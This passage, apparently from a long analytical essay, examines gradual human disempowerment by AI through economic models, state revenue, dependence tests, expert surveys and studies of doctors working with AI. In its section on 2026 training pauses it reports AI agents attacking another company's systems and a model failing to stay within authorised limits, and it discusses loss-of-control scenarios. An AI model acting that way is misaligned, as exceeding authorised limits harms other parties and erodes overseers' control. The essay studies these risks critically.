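Competition can spread the change even if no firm changes its mind. Let $s_0$ be the share of a market that automated firms hold at the start and $s_t$ their share after $t$ years. If they grow at a rate $g_a$ a year and firms that keep people in charge grow at $g_h$, then

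$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+g_a}{1+g_h}\right)^t.$$

Suppose automated firms start with 10 per cent of the market and grow by 10 per cent a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow by 2 per cent. The automated firms will have half the market after about 29 years. If they grow by 40 per cent a year, they will have half after about seven years. In both cases, the firms that keep people in charge grow every year, but their share of the market shrinks.

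People could use one kind of influence to defend another, for example by voting for a law that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because losing one kind of influence makes losing the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying against the law and persuading the public to oppose it. If they succeed, they grow richer and can lobby harder. AI-made entertainment might also change what people want, so that fewer of them object.

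In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this scenario doesn't require AI systems to disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or conspire. He thinks it does assume, though the paper doesn't say so, that people will increasingly let AI systems run without supervision because supervised systems lose to unsupervised ones. That seems plausible for trading, where seconds matter, but less obvious for running a school, where parents may pay more for a human head teacher.

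### A state that no longer lives on wages

One of the paper's examples is a state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on citizens' work. Such a state, Kulveit and colleagues argue, would have little incentive to make sure that its citizens are represented. Here is how its position might change, with invented figures:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
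| Yearly revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly revenue from taxes on company profits | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Share of the year's revenue lost if workers strike for a month | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Share lost if companies that pay half the profit taxes move abroad | 10% | 47.5% |

The state is twice as rich after automation and could afford to treat its citizens better. But a month-long strike that once cost it a fifteenth of its revenue now costs it almost nothing. (The table understates the change, because a strike before automation would have cut profits too.) A few companies, however, can threaten to take away nearly half its budget. If citizens want higher benefits and the companies want lower taxes, the finance minister has much more reason to listen to the companies.

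Automation also makes many citizens dependent on payments from the state, which previously depended on taxing their wages. A government that wanted to quieten protest could threaten to stop the payments, and protesters would have no wages to fall back on.

thezvi agrees with the conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. In his view ordinary people already have little effective say, and what they do have rests on what they could do if pushed: strike, rebel, or simply not turn up for work. This seems right, and it makes the police and the army more important than the tax office. A state whose soldiers and police are human has to keep enough of them loyal. If machines replaced them, a ruler could survive with far fewer supporters.

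Oil states offer a partial test, because they too can raise money without taxing wages. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So institutions that are already strong can survive when a state gets money from sources other than wages.

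Qatar is a closer parallel to an automated economy, since foreigners do most of the work there and citizens pay no income tax. Its citizens have little political power but live very well, so a population can prosper for decades under a government that does not need its labour. The country does need its foreign workers' labour, yet they have fared much worse, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Qatar's rulers are still human, though, and have relatives, neighbours and soldiers to keep content, so neither Qatar nor any other oil state has yet shown what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

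### Why dependence might not end badly

The Qatari case casts doubt on the argument's premise. If economies and governments that need people often serve them badly anyway, that need may protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues think. thezvi accepts that many regimes have treated their people terribly while relying on their work, but he notes that even a dictator had to keep people alive and able to produce and fight. On this view, the need for human participation has set a minimum below which few governments could safely let their people fall, and AI could remove that minimum.

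History also has examples of groups that lost power without coming to ruin. British aristocrats once dominated Parliament. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws, yet many aristocratic families kept their land, and their descendants lead comfortable lives. Humanity as a whole might also lose power and still live comfortably.

The comparison is only partly encouraging. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who also wanted safe streets, edible food and secure property. A factory owner who expropriated a duke would have weakened the law that protected his own factory. Russian aristocrats, who lost power in 1917 to revolutionaries with no such interest in property law, lost their estates and often their lives. People could therefore retire safely if whoever runs an AI economy still has reasons to uphold laws that protect them. Trade between humans and AI might provide such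 reasons. Most people also have no estate to retire on, so the example is more relevant to those who own land or shares than to those who live on wages.

Some economists expect ownership to solve the problem, since every AI system would belong to someone who could tell it what to do. thezvi attributes this assumption to the economist Tyler Cowen and rejects it because he expects many owners to let their systems act for themselves. Even if owners kept control of their systems, only some people would be owners. Citizens of the state in the table would have no more influence if five shareholders kept firm control of its AI companies.

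### Advisers that put their users first

Advanced AI systems could also help people defend themselves. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason to worry less, provided people avoid the other dangers of AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing "AI delegates" that represent people's interests faithfully and are quick enough to compete with other AI systems. A citizen's delegate could read every proposed law, warn her about those that would hurt her, and negotiate on her behalf.

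Better advice would help people who are losing influence because they don't notice it happening. It helps less when everyone sees the problem but anyone who acted alone would lose out. Suppose ten firms sell to the workers of one town. Each firm that automates saves $5 million a year in wages. But workers then have less to spend, so each of the ten firms, including the one that automated, loses $1 million a year in sales. A firm that automates is therefore $4 million better off, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves $5 million but loses $10 million in sales, leaving it $5 million worse off. An adviser that cared only about its own firm's interests would still recommend automating.

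The ten advisers might do better by negotiating an agreement to keep the staff. AI could make such agreements easier to draft and monitor, but somebody would still have to enforce them, and a firm in the next town that had not signed could undercut all ten. An adviser can tell its user how to use whatever influence she has, but it cannot give her any if she has none. She would also depend on the company that supplied the adviser, a problem Danaher warned about with citizens' personal AI systems.

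### How much time slow adoption gives

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate what AI can do in a laboratory from what organisations do with it. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms, laws and habits have to change around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect many jobs to shift to controlling AI. Institutions would then have time to notice and correct problems, as they did with earlier technologies.

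This is a serious objection to the expectation that the change will happen within a few years. thezvi reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that the process might take five to ten years, and suggests that the point of no return could come sooner. Neither claim is based on measurements of how quickly institutions hand over decisions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, societies could test limits on automation and revise them based on the results.

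Gradual change gives people time to respond, but they may not use it. In the market-share example, the automated firms took 29 years to win half the market, and nothing happened in any single year that would have made people act. Gradual change also gives organisations time to dismantle what they would need to go back. A factory rebuilt around electric motors could not quickly return to steam, but few owners minded because they still decided what the factory should make. An organisation that adopts AI may remove the people who could tell whether the system was still doing what the organisation wanted.

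Some people would not mind permanent dependence. 80,000 Hours grants that a world run by benevolent AI systems might be a kind of utopia, and that humanity may one day choose to hand over its future. It worries that people could do so unintentionally, on terms few would endorse. Even people who chose the arrangement could come to regret it, so the optimistic version also depends on whether they can reverse it.

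### What would happen if the system went away for a month

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone does not show this, because people who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone arguing that dependence could become permanent has to explain how each of these would stop working.

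A rough test of dependence is to ask what would fail if an organisation lost an AI system for a month, how soon it would fail, and what it would cost to carry on. A month is short enough that an organisation could try this in one department, but by the end of it overtime and postponed work would no longer hide the loss.

Take two hospitals that each have to read 1,000 scans a day, 300 of them urgent. In both, a program clears 600 scans and radiologists read the other 400. Hospital A has kept spare radiologists, who normally do other work. Hospital B has not. Ten years later, Hospital B has let retiring radiologists go without replacing them, and the program clears 800 scans. These are invented figures:

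| | Scans that staff can read per day without the program | Urgent scans left unread per day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Hospital B | 450 | 0 | 16,500 |
| Hospital B ten years later | 250 | 50 | 22,500 |

As long as the program works, all three rows look the same from outside, because every scan gets read. Hospital A could lose the program and manage with some delay. Hospital B would have to postpone thousands of routine scans, and some patients would learn too late that they had cancer. Ten years on, Hospital B would fail urgent patients on the first day without the program. As staff leave, the damage from losing the program jumps once those who remain can no longer cover the urgent cases.

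Hospital B could still recover by hiring radiologists from Hospital A. If every hospital had made the same savings, there would be nobody to hire, and training a radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school. So a dependence that one hospital can reverse in weeks may take a whole country many years. Whether the country could get through those years depends on what else fails during them.

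The result also depends on what the test removes. If one company's program fails and the hospital can switch to a competitor's the same afternoon, the loss is an inconvenience. But the hospital can switch only if the competitor has enough spare computers for its new customers and its program doesn't run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre as the one that failed. A hospital with three suppliers may still depend on a single model or data centre, so the test should remove whatever the suppliers share.

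A country could pass the test of a month without AI and still have no one with the authority and motive to order a withdrawal. In the state with the $200 billion budget, hospitals might cope well without AI, but the companies that supplied half the revenue could block any attempt to find out. A country could also lose that authority long before any harm was visible. thezvi quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but human extinction ten to twenty. These dates are guesses, but they illustrate why waiting for something to fail could be a poor way to learn that dependence has gone too far.

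### What the pauses of 2026 tested

AI developers showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their own work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company's systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

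These decisions count against the idea that competition leaves a company no room to slow down. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while competitors kept working. But it was withdrawing something it completely controlled and outsiders did not yet need. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reached the public, so no hospital or tax office had rearranged its work around it. A pause in training also leaves customers with the models they already use. Learning about society's dependence would require withdrawing a widely used model for long enough that people ran out of workarounds, and recording which services failed and whether competitors' models replaced it.

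On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. A company can take that step alone, but a common pace needs competitors and governments to agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

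Competition had already led Anthropic to weaken a safety commitment. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still decide not to do so alone.

Pacing frontier development would affect new models more than the spread of existing ones. A developer can halt a training run by giving an order to its own staff. To slow the use of AI, governments would have to restrain thousands of firms, each of which might gain by using more of it. thezvi considers this far harder than pausing development. The limited successes of 2026 concern only the pace of development.

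### What experts expected by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy. The paper defines this risk as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or lose mental capacity. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can revise their answers.

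For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 of the 272 claimed expertise on loss of agency.

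Even with precautions, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Only five risks remained above 10 per cent, and loss of human agency was not among them, so its average with precautions was between 5 and about 10 per cent. It was also not among the five risks that the experts considered most severe if everyone carried on as usual. Power centralization was among those five, with an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe that fell to 11 per cent with precautions.

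These figures cover any "catastrophe", which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy, so they are not estimates of permanent disempowerment. An expert who had a financial crash in mind could give the same answer as one who feared that humans would never regain control. The figures also cover only five years, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take longer. Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual social change, which could have lowered the rating. On the other hand, people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records, which could have raised it.

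The written comments address reversibility more directly. One expert feared that society would depend on millions of interacting AI agents so critically that people could not "just turn it off" and find the fault. The same expert expected loss of agency to get little attention over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes. Another gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without precautions and 5 per cent with them, and named gradual disempowerment as a reason. A third wrote that overreliance grows silently and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions have built it in. These are individual opinions, and none of the experts included a measurement of what would fail if AI were withdrawn.

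MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that some risks may persist because companies and countries compete, AI replaces human labour, and markets concentrate. Guardrails on individual models do little about these causes, so the summary also suggests competition policy and labour protections.

### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues offer remedies of the same kind but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They propose tracking how much influence humans and AI systems have over the economy, culture and politics. They also want governments to tax AI revenue progressively and share out the proceeds, require human oversight of key decisions, and restrict what AI systems can own. The last proposal conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights.

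The argument predicts a weakness in most of these measures. A tax on AI revenue would protect people's incomes, but it would also make the state depend on AI profits. Citizens might do better to own shares in the companies outright, because a government can stop a payment more easily than it can confiscate everyone's property. A ban on AI systems owning assets would be hard to enforce if people agreed to hold the assets for them, as thezvi expects many would. He also asks what human oversight would be worth if the overseers did not understand the decisions and knew they would lose their jobs for slowing things down.

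Preserving the ability to work without AI may be easier than deciding in advance how much to depend on it. Hospitals regularly run their backup generators to make sure they will start in a power cut. A hospital could similarly switch off its scan-reading program for a week each year, have radiologists read every scan, and publish the resulting delays and mistakes. A regulator could require the same of banks and tax offices, and limit further automation wherever the backlog during the exercise grew from one year to the next. The exercise would cost money and delay some scans, so a hospital competing on price would have good reason to skip it unless its competitors had to do it too.

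## Whether humans add anything when the AI is better

If a hospital's radiologists practise reading scans without their AI program for a week each year, the hospital can manage if the program fails. During the rest of the year, the program may read scans better than they do. Whether they should still be able to overrule it depends partly on whether a radiologist and the program together get more scans right than the program alone.

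*Augmentation* means that a human with AI does better than the human alone. *Synergy* means that the human with AI also does better than the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 per cent of scans correctly by herself, an AI program reads 90 per cent correctly by itself, and she reads 86 per cent correctly with its help. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the program alone reads more scans correctly than she does with its help.

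### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers, and they repeat this as new studies come out. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI.

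An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in a form that makes unlike measures comparable, such as exam marks and completion times. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. $J$ is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the way small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If people working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a $g$ of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 75.3.

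That is the gain Vaccaro and colleagues found over people working alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But people using AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). On the same test, the team would score about 3.5 points lower than its better member.

The second result is based on only 171 effect sizes, because just 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helps people, but without an AI-only result they can't show that people add anything. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers learn whether the human or the AI is better only by testing both, while a hospital that has to choose in advance may choose wrongly.

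Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 54 experiments may differ from the others, and that results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Because the agents accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, many of the systems tested were probably weaker than the models that did the analysis.

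The agents may also have made mistakes. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, as did another agent built on a different company's model. This agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the data it checked. But Kim and colleagues showed that models from different companies can make the same errors.

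The pattern is more convincing because the same researchers had found it before. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Nearly all of these experiments were different from those in the later study, and most used older kinds of AI. Every experiment had tested the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Teams did worse than their better member when people had to choose between fixed options. They seemed to do slightly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, though the gain was small enough to be chance.

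Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI, with a $g$ of −0.54. One group of researchers gave people three tasks with the same kind of screen and an AI system of the same accuracy. The results for two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
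|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 bird pictures, the AI would get 270 wrong and people using it only 100, so they must have corrected at least 170 of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 hotel reviews to be judged real or fake, the AI would get 270 wrong and people using it 310, so they must have rejected at least 40 of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding who is right when they disagree with it.

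### How a careful reviewer can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 40 of the errors. She leaves 94 per cent of the 900 right answers alone but wrongly overturns the other 54. The team ends up with 900 + 40 − 54 = 886 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.6 per cent.

In general, let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that she corrects, and $w$ the share of its right answers that she overturns. She improves accuracy only if

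$$w < \frac{c\,e}{1-e}.$$

If she corrects 40 per cent of errors and overturns 6 per cent of right answers, her effect depends on the AI she works with:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors she corrects per 1,000 cases | Right answers she overturns | Accuracy with her | Share of right answers she could overturn before doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 42 | 77.8% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 40 | 54 | 88.6% | 4.4% |
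| 98% | 8 | 59 | 92.9% | 0.8% |

The same reviewer greatly improves the weakest system's results but seriously worsens the best system's. As in the off-switch game, the person has to get better as the machine does, here because she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. If a system errs in 2 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors improves its results only if she leaves more than 99 per cent of its right answers alone.

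A clinician checking an AI's output may not catch many of its errors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that busy clinicians will keep missing errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. He expects better training to help only partly, since clinicians in a rushed hospital have little time to check.

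This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 errors she corrects are missed tumours and the 54 she introduces are unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want her to keep checking. A hospital that judges reviewers by accuracy alone could therefore dismiss someone who saves lives. To know whether reviewers help, it also has to count the kinds of error they fix and introduce.

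### Dividing the work and learning from results

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 study, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams might do better if the AI handled only the parts of a task at which it was clearly superior. Their 2026 results are consistent with this. Teams that divided the work in some way improved more on people alone than teams that did not, and also did better relative to whichever of the person or the AI was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. On average, those teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone, with a $g$ of 0.22, but with so few experiments the result could be due to chance.

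Dividing the work could help even if the doctor is worse than the AI over all the cases, provided that the AI's confidence is lower where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI that errs in 100 of 1,000 cases hands a doctor the 100 in which it is least confident. The AI would get only 60 of these right, while the doctor, deciding by herself, gets 75 right. The AI makes 60 errors in the other 900 cases, so the team makes 60 + 25 = 85 errors, and accuracy rises from 90 to 91.5 per cent. Nobody will catch the errors the AI makes when it is confident, because the doctor never sees those cases.

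Explanations might help a reviewer who does see every case, but the evidence is mixed. They made no significant difference to team performance in the 2024 study, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suggest why explanations may so often have failed. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that the typical experiment gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

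Teams did worse than their better member by 0.31 when people got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, and better by 0.30 when they got both. The second figure is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments compared otherwise similar people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Berger and colleagues want researchers to test the effect of feedback directly.

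Their idea makes sense for a radiologist. If the program explains a mark by pointing to a ragged edge, she can judge only whether that sounds plausible. After seeing enough biopsy results, she may learn that the program is usually right about ragged edges but mistakes old scars for tumours. She can then overrule it about scars and accept its other marks. Hospitals do not automatically give her this practice, because biopsy results may come back weeks later to a different department, and a patient she sends home may never have a biopsy.

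### Doctors with and without AI

Specialists in medical computing have a "fundamental theorem" that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that some recent results contradict it.

In a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues published in 2024, doctors diagnosed written cases, some of them with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), report that doctors who used only conventional resources had a median score of 74 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, and the doctors who had it did worse than GPT-4 alone. Inexperience may be one reason, since about a third of the doctors had never used generative AI before.

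Everett and colleagues tested whether a better design would help. They instructed GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy doctors worked through up to six of the same written cases in an hour. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85 per cent. Those who gave their own first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's and 82 per cent afterwards.

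So the new design helped doctors where plain GPT-4 had not. But the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, with a median of about 90, so the trial did not show that the doctors added anything. The difference between the AI and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, though the comparison included only 30 of the AI's answers and could have missed a real difference. Everett and colleagues call their study exploratory and point out that doctors in a clinic have to gather the facts that a written case supplies.

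When doctors went first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view, and fell in 12. The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if she had gone first, but 3 per cent if she had not. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from an AI system should therefore not show it her own beforehand, because their agreement would then be weak evidence that either is right.

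Another trial tested decisions about treatment, which often have no single correct answer. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that 46 doctors used a chatbot and 46 used only internet searches and medical references to decide what to do in five cases based on real patients. The doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, and both did better than the doctors without it. Jonathan Chen, one of the trial's senior researchers, had said for years that a human with a computer would do better than either alone. He now thinks researchers should ask which tasks suit humans and which suit computers.

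Some researchers have begun to build systems on that principle. Everett and colleagues cite 2020 work by Wilder and others on a program that looks for breast cancer in lymph tissue. Wilder's team trained it to do best where pathologists are weakest and to learn when to leave a case to them.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla went further. Their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, in the American Medical Association's journal JAMA, argues that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors using AI in five kinds of mental work: questioning patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. The four expect such systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows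 by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of them. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 trial of a small task with real patients may be more informative. People with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care.

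Emanuel and his co-authors cite the 2024 meta-analysis and "algorithm aversion" to explain why doctors would worsen the results of a system that outperforms them. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. About 75 per cent of studies of it have found the effect, and it is strongest among experts. In the override example, it would increase the number of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Emanuel and his co-authors also expect doctors who rely on AI to lose skill. As a precedent, they cite chess, where AI alone had overtaken teams of people and computers by 2017.

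Neal Khosla and his father Vinod, who helped write the essay, would profit if it persuaded regulators. Neal runs Curai Health, which provides medical care with AI, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* complains that JAMA did nothing to warn readers how this might bias the essay. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Neither point settles whether the essay is right. Other researchers produced much of its evidence, including the 2024 meta-analysis, and readers can check whether that evidence supports the essay's conclusion.

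The meta-analysis found that when an AI system was better than people, adding a person made the results worse on average. Most of the experiments let people overrule every answer, so the finding is a good reason to doubt that kind of review, but not to rule out every way of combining a doctor with an AI system. Chess is also an imperfect guide to medicine, because both players can see the whole board, while a patient may leave out the symptom that matters.

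In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that many of the studies measure steps in care instead of what happens to patients. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure. That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so its result counts against doctors using AI at least as much as it counts against AI working alone.

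Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, defends doctors who use AI. But he accepts that AI will often outperform doctors once someone has assembled the facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary. In Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, so they might describe the worst headache of the patient's life as just a bad one.

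They prefer a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI system questioned the patients and recommended treatment. Doctors who had access to its recommendations then made worse ones. This study supports their argument more directly, although the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discussing what seems to be the same study, notes that it covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases because its confidence was too low. A clinic would still need a doctor for those patients.

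More recent evidence from emergency rooms leaves a similar gap. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview got the diagnosis exactly or very nearly right in 67 per cent of 76 real cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two senior doctors. The model worked from notes taken when the patients arrived. Adam Rodman, who helped to lead the treatment trial, told Narang (2026) that such a result does not mean that simply deploying the model would improve care. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs immediate treatment before anyone knows the diagnosis.

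### What people may want besides accuracy

The right choice in some medical decisions depends on what the patient wants. In the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), physicians describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure for her heart rhythm. She mostly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren. Medication and monitoring also had good evidence behind them, and they suited her better.

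The headline is overstated, since a chatbot can ask a patient what matters most to her, and some patients may answer it more frankly than they would a doctor. But a system trained only to improve medical outcomes may recommend surgery without asking, and a test of accuracy could count that recommendation as correct even if it is wrong for her.

Wachter's broader objection is that doctors do many things besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and that patients will still value those things. He compares doctors to doormen, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains. People expected automatic doors to make doormen redundant, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping a doorman, letting doctors overrule a better system might kill people.

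Both can be right, because talking to a patient and overruling a diagnosis are separate jobs. A doctor could explain a diagnosis, find out what the patient fears and help her choose a treatment without having the power to change the diagnosis. Prasad adds that a nurse with a good bedside manner could comfort a cancer patient instead of an oncologist. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says that medicine "is not a collection of tasks", and a patient may well lose something if a machine diagnoses her and a stranger consoles her. That is a reason to ask patients what they prefer and how much accuracy they would give up to get it.

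Another reason to keep a person involved is responsibility, and some laws require it. Patients want somebody to answer for a mistake, but a doctor who signs off on an AI system's decisions may be the wrong person to blame. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor for trusting a system that was right the last 20 times. Twenty correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a system that errs in one case out of ten would get 20 in a row right about 12 per cent of the time. Yet a doctor with a full waiting room has little time to investigate further, and if she overrules the system more often to protect herself, she may harm more patients than she saves. The hospital chose the system and can see its record over thousands of cases, so it could accept liability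 for the decisions the system makes alone and hold the doctor responsible for the cases it passes to her.

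## Whether reliance wears down skill and judgement

If a hospital lets an AI system decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor, the doctor gets the hardest cases and loses the easier ones she used to practise on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who monitor automated industrial plants.

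Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automatic system fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the machine may have become a beginner again. Taking over after something has gone wrong also demands more skill than routine operation.

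Knowledge fades too. According to Bainbridge, people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for that. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never get the same practice. An automated system can therefore seem safe as long as people with manual experience still work there.

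Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial control, so separate evidence is needed to show whether relying on AI wears down skill in diagnosis, programming or arithmetic. Most of that evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Finding growths without the AI

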